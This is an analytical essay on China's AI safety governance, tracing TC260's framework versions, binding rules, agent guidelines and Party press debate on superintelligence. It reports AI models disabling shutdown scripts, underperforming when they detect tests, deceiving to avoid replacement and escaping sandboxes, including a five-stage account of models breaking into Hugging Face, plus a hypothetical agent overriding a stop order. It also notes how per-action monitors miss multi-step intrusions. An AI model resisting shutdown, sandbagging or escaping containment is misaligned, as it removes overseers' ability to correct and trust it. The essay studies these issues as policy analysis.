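In September 2024 a Chinese standards committee warned that machines might one day compete with humans for control. The warning appeared in the AI Safety Governance Framework, a guide for companies and officials that the committee wrote under the direction of the CAC, the regulator of online content and AI services. The committee has revised the framework every September since, and its warnings have become more concrete. However, the framework is voluntary for companies, and the binding AI rules mainly cover what a system may write and how it treats its users.

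### The warnings of 2024 and 2025

The committee, known as TC260, sets technical standards for cybersecurity. It released the first version on 9 September 2024 to carry out Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, in which developers were told to keep AI under human control. SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards, circulated it in English as *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024).

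The drafters went well beyond the initiative. In Reuters' paraphrase, published in The Straits Times as *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), they said they could not rule out that an AI system might one day gain outside resources on its own, copy itself, "develop self-awareness and seek external power", and so compete with humans for control. Saying only that something cannot be ruled out is a weak claim about any future technology.

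Most of this scenario fits the basic argument that AI could be dangerous. Computing power, spare copies and influence are useful for almost any goal, so a system does not need an unusual goal to pursue them. Self-awareness is the exception, because a program can copy itself to another server without being aware of anything. A theorist who thinks machines cannot be conscious could dismiss the whole sequence because of that one step.

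In 2025, according to Reuters, the drafters added that AI might make a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before it acquired resources, copied itself and sought power. If systems improve gradually, inspectors can notice small acts of disobedience and tighten the rules, but after a leap, the first disobedience they see may come from a system they can no longer stop. The drafters also added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control".

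An expert interpretation on the CAC's website described the danger more starkly. According to The Straits Times, it explained the principle as a guard against loss of control that threatens human survival and development, and mentioned the possibility of "AI breaking loose". The regulator chose to publish this threat-oriented framing, but Chinese regulators often post essays by specialists to explain new documents, and these essays have no legal force.

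By 2026 the framework itself used similar words. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) calls for prompt action against risks to people's lawful rights, the public interest, national security and "human survival and development" (人类生存发展). It also calls for research into shared norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks.

| Version | How people might lose control | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
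| 1.0, September 2024 | AI gains resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power | |
| 2.0, September 2025 | A sudden leap in intelligence comes first | The principle of preventing loss of control; more on jobs and ethics |
| 3.0, September 2026 | Models break rules to finish tasks; AI improves itself faster than people can foresee | Separate sections on agents and robots; a guide to managing agents |

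### Models that refuse to stop

TC260 released the third version on 14 September 2026, less than two weeks before Xi's state visit to Washington. In the preface, the drafters write that AI is already speeding up its own development, as models learn by themselves and recursively improve. They call for "attention and vigilance" (关注和警惕) because the pace and direction of this development may exceed what humans can foresee and control.

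That is the mechanism behind an intelligence explosion, although the preface doesn't use the term. Suppose a system takes 12 months to design a better successor, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before. The second takes six months, the third takes three, and all later generations arrive within 24 months of the start. A committee that revised its guide once a year would see one new generation before its first revision and all the others before its second. In practice, shortages of chips and electricity would slow this down, and improvements may become harder to find after engineers have made the easy ones. The preface doesn't specify a speed.

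The main text is about behaviour that testers have already reported. The drafters warn that a model may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation to complete a task. It may also deceive its testers, hide its real abilities and refuse users' instructions. A box describes three kinds of case, which the drafters attribute to industry reports.

- Some models, after an order to shut down, altered or disabled the shutdown script and continued their task.
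- Some detected that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done.
- Some broke out of a test environment and into real systems outside it, in order to raise their scores.

The box names no companies, but its last case closely resembles an intrusion in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The Straits Times also reports that a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got around the British AI Security Institute's sandbox (a closed test environment) in August.

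These cases are better evidence than the 2024 scenario because they happened, but they fall far short of a machine that nobody can stop. In many shutdown experiments, testers tell a model to finish a job and then tell it to stop, so a refusal may only mean that it prioritised the wrong instruction. Breaking into an outside company's computers is harder to explain that way. The drafters write of "individual" models and do not claim that such behaviour is common.

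None of these cases requires self-awareness. In late September the state broadcaster's website published an expert's answer on this point under the title *AI失控不代表其产生自主意识* ("AI out of control does not mean it has developed autonomous consciousness"). He said researchers had only given the model a task, and it had made and carried out its own plan for completing it. The bearings scheduler that ignored an order to stop worked in the same way. Explaining the danger through goals makes it more credible, because the explanation doesn't depend on machine consciousness, which was the easiest part to dismiss.

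The drafters also do not choose, as the theorists do, between treating AI as a tool and treating it as a subject. In a single paragraph of 3.0, they call AI a "technical tool" for developing the productive forces, which people may misuse, and a science that extends human intelligence, which may "even" escape human control. Yang Jianlei of Beihang University treats AI's status as a tool as a reason not to fear it, but TC260's drafters evidently see no contradiction between calling AI a tool and warning that it may escape control.

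Under a Chinese guide to AI agents, as described by a columnist in the South Korean outlet OhmyNews, each agent should receive its own identity and only the access its job requires, and a person should approve risky operations. When an agent is retired, staff should revoke its credentials and stop any processes it has left running. The columnist compares this to hiring an employee, delegating work and handling a departure, and concludes that China has redefined agents as actors inside an organisation and no longer as tools. That conclusion goes too far, since the drafters kept the word "tool". A ministry can grant and revoke an agent's access without deciding whether the agent is a subject.

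### Who writes the scenarios

TC260 organised the drafting of 3.0 under the CAC's guidance. The official notice, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), names the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre as participants and mentions other research institutes and companies. OhmyNews puts the number of organisations at 26.

A related TC260 guide on AI applications, circulated for comment in January 2026, has a fuller list. Its drafters included Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Xiaomi and Volcano Engine (ByteDance's cloud business), as well as two state banks and about a dozen government institutes. The companies therefore help write guidance that may later bind them. This is normal in standards work in most countries, because companies know how their products behave, but it also gives them a chance to soften the wording.

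Ideas about superintelligence can reach the drafters in several ways. Scientists who worry about it advise officials. Fan Kefeng, an expert named in the Fudan report on superintelligence by Yang Qingfeng and colleagues, works at the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which is listed first among the drafters of the January guide. This is a possible route, though there is no sign that the report influenced the framework. Published industry reports may be another, since the drafters of the box on models that refuse to shut down say they took the cases from such reports.

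Officials also have their own reason to write down catastrophes, because the Party asks them to practise "bottom-line thinking" (底线思维), which means preparing for the worst outcome before pursuing the best one. In *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, Weng Chunlu (2025), a doctoral student at the Central Party School, starts from this principle. He imagines an AI "Chernobyl" and proposes safety thresholds, worst-case planning and backup systems.

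A student's article has no authority, but it shows that an official could plan for an AI catastrophe without citing foreign philosophers. The comparison with Chernobyl is limited, however, because the reactor had no goals and did not resist its operators. An official could prepare for that kind of disaster without accepting that a machine might have goals and resist its operators.

### What companies must do

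Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, describe the second version of the framework as non-binding but think it could preview technical standards and perhaps regulations. AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the first version as "enacted", which can easily lead foreign readers to think it is binding.

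Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told the state broadcaster that regulators cannot punish a company for ignoring the framework but can use it as a standard when they supervise the company under other rules (interview republished by 杭州网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). He also expects companies that follow it to earn more trust from customers. Supervision is the stronger incentive, since a Chinese AI company depends on the CAC's goodwill for much of its business.

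The table shows how far each document binds companies and which of its provisions comes closest to control of a system's behaviour.

| Document | Force | Closest provision |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Binding on services offered to the public | Stop illegal output and retrain the model |
| Rules on human-like services, July 2026 | Binding | Protect users from harmful dependence |
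| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Joint policy of three government bodies | Detect, block and recover from improper behaviour |
| National standard on agent safety | Mandatory once issued | Still being drafted |
| AI law | None yet | Still under study |
| Framework 3.0 | Voluntary | Keep AI under human control |

The 2023 measures require companies to "uphold core socialist values" (坚持社会主义核心价值观), an official list of twelve virtues that includes patriotism, democracy and harmony. The same clause forbids content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

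These measures are enforceable, but they don't apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory would probably discover a dangerous new ability in its own tests months before any public release, and the measures would not require it to do anything during that time.

The rules on human-like services cover chatbots that act as friends, partners or relatives. In its December 2025 draft, the CAC wanted companies to remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and to have a human take over the conversation when a user talked of suicide. The agency worried that lonely people and children would become attached to a machine. A companion chatbot can cause that kind of harm while fully under the control of the company that runs it.

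The agent guidelines come closest to the framework's concerns. According to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, the cyberspace regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued the guidelines together, and the guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Under the guidelines, developers should get better at detecting, interrupting and reversing improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. It is unclear what penalty, if any, a company would face for not following them.

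Agents may also work too fast for the user's final say to be much of a check. If an agent makes 2,000 decisions a day and its user spends ten seconds on each, checking them takes more than five and a half hours. Most users would start approving them in batches. The framework's guide to agents avoids some of this checking by calling for human approval only for risky operations, but someone then has to decide in advance which operations are risky.

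China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Outlook India that it would be the first of its kind in the world. The agent identity standard that China has already published is only guidance, as its GB/Z prefix indicates.

The State Council put an AI law on its legislative plan in 2023. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up its research into AI legislation, so the law is probably not close to finished.

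None of the known duties in these documents applies specifically to a superhuman system. No company has to stop training when a model reaches a certain level of ability, or prove before release that people could still shut it down. The nearest equivalent is in the voluntary framework, which grades risk by the setting in which a system is used, its number of users and its "level of intelligence" (智能化水平). A superhuman system would presumably receive a high grade, but that wouldn't oblige the developer to stop.

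### Three kinds of control

The word "controllable" (可控) can mean at least three things in Chinese writing on AI, and TC260's third version covers all of them.

The first is independence from foreign suppliers. The drafters list foreign export controls and technological monopolies among the safety risks inherent in AI, alongside false answers and biased algorithms. Because 安全 means both safety and security, an American ban on chip sales naturally falls under it, even though such a ban is not a property of a model.

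The second meaning is political control of content. The drafters worry that attackers will trick a model into producing illegal information, which in China includes much political speech. The third meaning is human control of what a system does. After describing the models that refused to shut down, the drafters write that such behaviour challenges AI's "controllability" and "interruptibility" (可中断性). "Interruptibility" is the more useful word because a tester can check it by trying to interrupt the system.

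Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of "loss of control" for AI in Chinese writing. It distinguishes between a machine no longer following rules or human wishes and people losing the ability to manage it. A crashed delivery robot fits only the first description, because its owner can still pick it up and carry it away.

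An invented example shows why the three kinds of control need separate tests. A company in Hangzhou trains a model on Huawei chips using Chinese software, so it loses nothing when Washington tightens export controls. Testers ask the model 2,000 politically sensitive questions, and it gives an approved answer or declines to answer in 99 per cent of cases. The company then sells the model to a city government as an agent.

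One evening the land office tells the agent to move 50,000 property records into a new database by morning. At midnight, when it has moved 10,000, a clerk notices that one in five is garbled and orders it to stop. The model, which was rewarded in training for finishing jobs, disables the stop script and continues. By morning the office has 10,000 garbled records instead of 2,000. The model uses no foreign parts and has produced no text the Party would object to.

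The company could have tested for this by interrupting the model during a job. It would be encouraging if the model obeyed all of 100 stop orders, but some models behave better when they detect a test, so the company would also have to interrupt it without warning during ordinary work.

Political control can also conflict with control by users. The content rules require a model to refuse some user requests, while the framework lists refusing users' instructions as a warning sign. A developer can try to train a model to refuse only what the law forbids, but then has to rely on the model to identify it correctly.

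The problem is more serious for models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Leading Chinese companies release many models this way. The third version points out that anyone can remove the safety training from such a model, and that the developer cannot update every copy. Removing the training shifts some control over the model from the Party to the user.

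### Whether the warning costs anything

There are reasons to suspect that all this is only paperwork. An official can put a worst case into a voluntary guide without spending money or offending any company, and has some protection if it happens. The drafters also call innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务) in the same paragraph that asks for research on catastrophic risks, so an official who had to choose between the two would know which to favour.

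The framework is also useful abroad, and TC260 publishes it with a full English translation. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reports that foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun cited the third version, released the day before, when reporters asked about warnings from American AI researchers. Guo spoke of preventing AI from "getting out of control" but did not blame anyone in China for building it too quickly.

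Not all security officials rank the danger as highly as TC260 does. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, set out six risks of AI in a magazine article published the day before the framework. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* lists them as threats to political security, automated cyberattacks, leaks of secrets, foreign monopolies, strain on social governance and changes in warfare. AI escaping human control is not among them. Chen runs an intelligence service, so he would naturally think first about spies and hostile states, but he would probably have included loss of control if he saw it as one of the main dangers.

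Three days after the framework's release, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutions published a five-stage road map towards AI that improves itself, a development TC260 had just urged vigilance about. This is the hardest evidence for the framework's supporters to explain. According to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, the last stage is a system that keeps refining the methods used to improve AI. The researchers called it "The Last AI Built by Humans". ByteDance's cloud business had helped to draft the TC260 guide in January.

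The researchers were hardly defying the regulator, because the framework's preface is a request to watch self-improving AI closely, which people building it can also do. They must also have finished most of the paper before the framework came out. In the paper, they asked for strict safeguards and gave no date for reaching the final stage.

The main reason to take the regulators seriously is what they have done about agents. In two years, the warning about loss of control has moved from speculation about self-aware machines to documented cases, and then into a guide for managing agents and a joint policy of three government bodies. It may soon be part of a mandatory standard. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC uses the yearly revisions to keep its influence without passing new binding laws. If so, a voluntary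 text is an ordinary way for the CAC to govern and doesn't by itself indicate a lack of interest. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems, which is behaviour a regulator can test for and forbid.

This suggests that regulators have absorbed part of the idea. They accept that a machine pursuing a goal may deceive its testers and ignore an order to stop, and they are trying to write requirements for agents that address this. They have not done the same for a superintelligence that people could not stop even if they noticed the problem. The idea has therefore only partly reached the fourth degree of uptake, in which officials write it into rules. The state is not known to have delayed any model because of it. Baidu did wait a long time to open its chatbot to the public in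 2023, but that was while officials were putting the content rules in place.

Even the more modest requirements depend on inspectors who can measure whether a company meets them. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, said in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China urgently needs routine professional testing of models' safety guardrails, training data and open-source components. The framework's drafters want companies to assess themselves first, outside bodies to verify the results and regulators to carry out spot checks. Spot checks would reveal little about a model that behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested.

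## What the Party press prints, rewrites and rejects

Standards committees write for specialists, so an official who doesn't work on AI is more likely to come across superintelligence in *People's Daily* or *Qiushi*, if at all. In 2026 both published warnings that AI might escape human control, and in January *People's Daily* even printed an argument for developing AI more slowly. Yet when American AI companies called for a slowdown in September, Chinese newspapers and the foreign ministry attacked the idea.

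### Zeng Yi in *People's Daily*

On 9 January *People's Daily* published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026), "Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence", a conversation between Peng Fei, one of its commentators, and Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who also heads a Beijing institute for AI safety. Peng began by noting that since October 2025 many scientists and public figures had signed a statement calling for a pause in the development of superintelligence. He asked why people who were enthusiastic about AGI had so many misgivings about what might follow it.

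Zeng answered by distinguishing AGI from superintelligence. He said AGI, as people now use the term, is an "information-processing tool" (信息处理工具) that approaches or matches human intelligence. Superintelligence would surpass people in every respect and come close to being alive (接近生命的存在). He said it would be conscious, hard for people to understand and even harder for them to control.

This division keeps AGI within the orthodox theory that machines are tools and puts superintelligence outside it. It is also convenient for the state. State plans mention AGI but not superintelligence, so an official could accept all of Zeng's fears about superintelligence and still fund everything in the Five-Year Plan.

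However, Zeng's own evidence makes it hard to maintain the distinction between tools and conscious machines. He cited research in which mainstream language models used deception to avoid replacement, and hid their misconduct when they noticed they were being tested. He said that if AGI already behaves like this, superintelligence will be worse. But then the problem starts with the tools, before any machine is conscious.

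Peng then objected, as many economists would, that earlier technological revolutions also caused upheaval, and people eventually learned to keep the benefits and limit the harm. Zeng replied that superintelligence cannot be compared with any tool in history. He sees the central risk as "alignment failure and loss of control" (对齐失败和失控), because the machine's great ability could magnify a slight difference between its goals and human values into a catastrophe.

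Suppose managers ask an AI system to shorten a hospital's waiting list. A weak system rearranges appointments, and the list shrinks because doctors see patients sooner. A far more capable system works out that it can shorten the list faster by persuading local doctors to refer fewer patients. Both systems have the same slightly flawed goal, since a short list is not quite the same as a healthy public, but only the second is capable enough for the flaw to do much damage.

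Zeng wanted safety to be like a gene that nobody can delete from a model, and said companies must not lower their guardrails to protect performance. He thought rounds of attack, defence and evaluation could deal with leaks of private data and false information. He did not expect today's main method of teaching models human values, in which people rate a model's answers and engineers train it towards the ones they prefer, to work on a superintelligence. Zeng gave no reason, but safety researchers usually point out that people cannot reliably rate work they do not understand. He hoped instead that a superintelligence would develop moral intuition, empathy and altruism by itself. This is the weakest part of the interview, because he offered no method for bringing it about, and his own example of models that hide misconduct shows how hard it would be to tell a moral machine from one that only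 appears moral.

Still, *People's Daily* printed in Chinese, for domestic readers, every step of the basic argument that AI is dangerous, up to a disaster from which humanity never recovers (万劫不复).

It also printed a recommendation to slow down. Peng complained that some developed countries had the accelerator "pressed to the floor" (油门踩到底) in superintelligence research. Zeng called for an international body with the power to enforce decisions, and said that states, especially developed countries with the most advanced technology, must prevent blind development where there are no rules. He praised the formula of coordinating development and security, but concluded that it is better to "slow the pace slightly" (稍稍放慢节奏) and make the foundations safe than to rush.

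The interview does not have the authority of an editorial or an unsigned commentator's article, and the newspaper's website files it under opinion. But one of the paper's own commentators chose the subject, asked the questions and let the interview end with the call for a slower pace. Five weeks later *China Daily*, the state's main English-language newspaper, published excerpts from the conversation (Zeng and Peng, 2026, *Superintelligence development*) with "Better slow than sorry" in the headline. The editors added that the views were not necessarily those of *China Daily*. Newspapers routinely attach such notes to opinion pieces, and an editor who disliked the advice to slow down could easily have chosen a different headline.

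### The break-in at Hugging Face

A few days after the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI disclosed that two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had carried it out. On 24 July *Qiushi*'s website published an account of the affair, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), roughly "Who takes the blame if AI slips out of control?" The byline, Zhong Yan, may be a pen name, as Zhong Caiwen is in *People's Daily*.

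Zhong Yan described the break-in in five stages.

1. OpenAI tested how well the models could find and exploit security flaws, and relaxed their safety limits to measure their full ability.
2. As a last safeguard, staff gave the models no direct access to the internet.
3. The models exploited a flaw to get out of their closed environment and reach the internet.
4. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about the test.
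5. They found a route into its servers, explored them and collected information.

Zhong Yan compared the models to a student who climbs out of an exam room and searches the teacher's drawers for the answers. METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, later concluded that the attack seemed aimed more at learning how the test's scoring program worked than at stealing answers.

The essay explains the danger well. Zhong Yan retells Bostrom's story of a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which gradually turns the Earth into a lump of rock covered in them. Like the scheduler at the ball-bearing plant, the machine has no malice. Zhong Yan adds that an AI system can combine hundreds or thousands of small operations into a path its designers never imagined, so the overall result can be unsafe even if each exchange with the system has been checked and found safe.

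An engineer may read a configuration file, test a connection and copy a password on an ordinary day. A monitor that examines each action separately could therefore approve all of them and miss an intrusion made up of the same steps.

Zhong Yan gives both sides of the debate over whether AI might escape control. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, told the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai that the chance of AI completely escaping control was 10 to 20 per cent. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks that people who expect machines to take over are projecting human behaviour onto them. Zhong Yan reports that a growing number of people regard the risk as real, and clearly leans towards their view.

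Zhong Yan's remedy, however, is to speed up AI governance while continuing to develop the technology, and "absolutely not" (决不是) to refuse to develop or use it. Zhong Yan argues that Europe regulates too strictly and harms innovation, while the United States leaves too much to the market and pays too little attention to safety, which could send AI "off the rails" (脱轨). Zhong Yan cites the break-in as proof.

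OpenAI deserves some of the blame, since its staff relaxed the models' limits and their closed environment had a hole. But blaming American governance fits poorly with the paperclip story a few paragraphs earlier. If any sufficiently capable system with a goal and enough tools may find such a path, a Chinese laboratory that runs the same test takes the same risk. Weeks later, Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model, got around a closed test environment in Britain.

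The piece also appeared nine days after Wen Ping insisted in *Qiushi*'s print edition that AI must remain a tool. The two essays are compatible because Zhong Yan never says that a machine is a subject or has a mind. A week before Zhong Yan's essay, Xi had also made the topic safer to discuss by calling for timely improvement of measures to prevent loss of control (防范失控) in *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话* (2026). Zhong Yan quotes other lines from the speech, so an editor could treat the essay as elaborating on Xi's remarks.

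In the speech, Xi compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, and other writers used the same image. Yang Zekun, a researcher at Renmin University, wrote in *Beijing Daily* that governing AI is "absolutely not" a way of holding technology back (*构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系*). He opposed both uncontrolled growth and excessive restriction, which he compared to giving up food for fear of choking.

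In August Chen Bailiang and Li Minrong, who are affiliated with a centre for the study of Xi Jinping Thought in Fujian, explained the image of AI as a horse that should run both fast and steadily in *People's Daily* (*让人工智能这匹千里马跑得又快又稳*). They wrote that stability without speed is stagnation, while speed without steadiness is a gamble. They argued that AI rewards the winner so heavily that a country one step behind may lose control of its own position. They also wrote that technology out of control could harm people and cancel any gain in speed.

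*People's Daily* presented a slower pace as the safe choice in January and as a danger in August. This does not prove that the newspaper changed its position, because the January text was an interview with a safety specialist and the August text was by two people whose job is to explain Xi's words. But Xi's image of the horse makes Zeng's advice harder to repeat. A writer can still ask for steadiness, but also asking for less speed would disregard the other half of Xi's sentence.

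### The American calls to slow down

In the first half of September several people at American AI companies warned that they might be losing control of what they were building. Chinese outlets relayed these warnings enthusiastically. On 10 September the Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网) published a long summary of an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026) says that large-scale computing has produced something that is "no longer an obedient traditional tool", and that no laboratory has worked out how to monitor and align it. It compares engineers to gardeners in an enormous greenhouse, who supply the soil and nourishment but cannot read what has grown inside the model line by line as they would read ordinary code.

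On the same day, the website of *Guangming Daily*, another Party newspaper, reposted a *Global Times* report on three Anthropic researchers who had warned that out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. The report, translated by David Cowhig in *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (2026), kept their caveat that they did not consider a grave threat imminent. Chinese readers could therefore read the warning in a state newspaper within two days of its appearance in the American outlet Axios.

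Chinese officials and newspapers were much less welcoming when the heads of American companies called for slower development of the most advanced models. *China Daily* described their appeals as a "coordinated play", *Global Times* said they came from a Cold War playbook, and the foreign ministry called them fearmongering.

The suspicion is understandable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is also a harsh critic of the Chinese political system, so Chinese readers were unlikely to see him as neutral. A freeze in September would also have left China without the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos, which the Americans already had. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, the host cites an American think tank's estimate that a Chinese company will match that ability in February 2027, while a co-founder of the Chinese company Zhipu expects this before the end of 2026.

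But a company may profit from a slowdown that the world also needs, so exposing its motive does not answer its argument. The theory of a coordinated American plan is also hard to reconcile with President Trump's opposition to the slowdown. He argued that the United States must not lose its lead to China.

Gao Wen, the computer scientist who once briefed Xi, engaged more with the substance at a forum in Hong Kong. According to a Russian summary of a *South China Morning Post* report, he said that development comes first and that fears should not lead to restrictions that hold AI back. He made an exception for systems that might go beyond their design or change their own goals. This large exception covers the kind of system that most worries safety researchers. Applying it would also require a way to identify such a system before it did either.

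### Danger to the Party

State security officials have a different idea of what is at risk. In mid-September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published a list of six AI risks, including one to political security, which in Chinese usage means above all the security of Party leadership and the socialist system. The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact on communist party* (2026) reports that he sees an immediate risk to the Party's hold on power, but this is a foreign newspaper's paraphrase, and "immediate" may be stronger than what he wrote.

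Fu Xiaoqiang gave a fuller account of this kind of threat on the front page of *Study Times*, the Central Party School's newspaper, on 26 November. Fu heads a think tank linked to the intelligence services. According to the summary in Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026), he writes that technology develops faster than institutions, so risks build up in areas without rules. He says forged videos and the manipulation of opinion could weaken trust, change the public's mood and interfere with the state's decisions. Because finance, information and supply chains are so connected, a single false report could set off a reaction far larger than the original event.

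Fu wants officials to prepare for the worst, but his worst case requires only people with good forgery software, not machines that have their own goals or refuse orders. His main remedy is more AI, in the form of a national network that would combine data from different agencies and detect threats in real time. He also asks for stronger central Party leadership over national security, faster legislation and less dependence on foreign technology.

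A warning about AI can therefore sound grave and still leave out superintelligence. Xi gave a similarly grave warning about the internet in his speech to the Politburo's 2025 study session on internet governance, which *Qiushi* scheduled for its issue of 1 December 2026. According to the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, he said that a Party that cannot master the internet cannot stay in power for long, and that this is "by no means alarmism" (绝不是危言耸听). On AI, he asked for clear labels on machine-generated content.

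### *Qiushi* on the intelligence explosion

In mid-November, a few days before Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen, *Qiushi* published the year's gravest warning about AI. The journal said that in an intelligence explosion, AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong. Zhong Yan had described such an AI in July, but only as a philosopher's thought experiment.

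The Chinese term was 智能爆发, which can also mean a looser "burst", and some Chinese readers took it that way. The loosest reading, a boom in AI products, is unlikely given the rest of the warning, because such a boom would not give machines goals of their own. But the phrase could still refer to a sudden jump in ability caused by something other than AI improving AI, like the "leap" in TC260's 2025 framework.

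The language about survival was also not new to Chinese officials. An expert had used it on the CAC's website in 2025, and TC260 had put it in the framework two months before the journal published it. The new element was the publisher. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who has studied China's AI regulation for years, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The LessWrong post acknowledges that others might read it as the journal's own opinion and not a change of policy.

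Resolving that disagreement depends on who wrote the piece and where it ran, and the summary at the top of the post gives neither. An editorial in the print journal would carry far more weight than a signed website essay like Zhong Yan's. Until the byline and place of publication are known, it is safer to treat the warning as proof that *Qiushi*'s editors consider the idea acceptable to print than as the Party's position.

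The print edition was covering the summit at the time. 經濟通's *《求是》刊習近平歷年APEC峰會有關「攜手共建亞太命運共同體」重要論述* reported on 16 November that the latest issue carried a compilation of Xi's remarks to APEC summits since 2013. The AI warning may have had a diplomatic purpose too, since Xi was about to tell Trump that AI must always remain under human control. It may equally have followed from the September framework, which had already made human survival an acceptable subject.

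Whatever its rank, the piece did not call for slowing down. Less than two weeks later, *Global Times* mocked the idea that China might. The *New York Times* had published an opinion article predicting that Beijing would eventually panic about AI and clamp down on its own companies. Its reply, *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China's AI*, called this closer to fiction than analysis and attributed China's progress to "well-considered policy guidance". It described Americans as stuck in a political argument over whether to slow AI "arbitrarily" and said the Chinese discussion remained "clear-eyed".

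### What passes and what changes

Chinese editors have printed a wide range of dangers this year, but they have been much less flexible about speed.

| Text | What is in danger | Position on the pace of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Zeng Yi, *People's Daily*, January | Human society | Slow down slightly |
| Zhong Yan, *Qiushi* website, July | Human control over AI | Keep developing; speed up governance |
| Chen and Li, *People's Daily*, August | People's rights, social order, human well-being | Run fast and steadily |
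| Fu Xiaoqiang, *Study Times*, November | Social trust, the state's decisions | Speed up legislation |
| *Qiushi*, November | Human survival | No call to slow down |

The Party press seems to print warnings readily when they support stronger state governance or criticize American companies, and to resist them when they imply that China should slow down. According to CNA's summary in September, policymakers see AI as a powerful technology that can be governed, which fits four of these five texts reasonably well.

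Writers often change the warning as they restate it. *人工智能生存性风险* ("Existential risks of AI"), a 2024 article by Yao Xu and Zhang Ao, two scholars at Fudan University, is an early example. In the abstract, they accept that AI might lead to human extinction and trace existential risk mainly to machines with the wrong goals. They then say that such errors have already caused social problems with algorithms and jobs, which extends "existential" well beyond threats to human survival. They end by recommending that states coordinate development and security and narrow the gap in governance between rich and poor countries. These measures may be worthwhile, but they would have little effect on a machine that resists correction.

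The January interview, in which Zeng asked for a slower pace in the Central Committee's own newspaper, is a weaker counterexample than it looks. He was talking about superintelligence, which no Chinese plan aims to build, so slowing it down would have required very little of China. He also placed the heaviest duty on developed countries, and China does not count itself among them. Finally, the proposal to slow down still came from an international petition in January. By September, American companies whose models were ahead of China's were proposing it, and their proposal covered the advanced models that Chinese companies were trying to match.

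Part of the interview does suggest restraint by Chinese companies. Zeng's closing sentence is not limited to foreigners, and he also said that no one should weaken a model's guardrails to preserve its performance. A Chinese company that took this seriously would release some models later. So the editors had no firm rule in January against suggesting restraint, though they may have been stricter after Xi's speech in July.

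The first half of the pattern is also too easy to satisfy. Nearly everyone who warns about AI wants some form of governance, and most of the leading AI companies are American, so almost any warning would qualify. The second half is more useful because it could turn out to be wrong. If a commentator in *People's Daily* asked Chinese laboratories to delay a model, or *Qiushi* blamed Chinese regulators for the escape of a Chinese model such as Kimi K3, that would be strong evidence against the pattern.

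Even if the pattern holds, it is weak evidence of what the leadership believes. Leaders who thought superintelligence was a fantasy would reject an American proposal to freeze the race while China was behind, but so might leaders who were terrified of it, because they would not trust the Americans to stop and would not want the first such machine to be American. Trump refused for much the same reason, so the reasoning doesn't depend on Marxism. A proposal that let China catch up first, or that each side could verify, would be a better test.

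### What the censors leave alone

Chinese commercial media discuss human extinction openly. In July Zeng Yi said at the World Peace Forum in Beijing that there had always been a risk of AI replacing humans and causing their extinction. A Guancha report, reposted on the well-known portal Sina, took its headline from this remark. Guancha's article on Pachocki, which said AI was no longer an obedient tool, also appeared on the large news portal ifeng. Both articles contradict the orthodox view of machines more directly than most academic papers do.

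On 13 September Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the AI company DeepSeek, published a blog post about living alongside systems with superhuman abilities. He predicted that society would move towards either communism or a world in which a few companies control the most advanced AI. In the translation in ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, he started to describe the communist future but broke off, worried that the post would not "clear the censors". He wrote about superhuman AI and machines taking his own job without that hesitation, which suggests that he thought the communist future was the riskier subject. Five days later the post was still online, and several Chinese outlets, including the state-owned Yicai, had covered it sympathetically.

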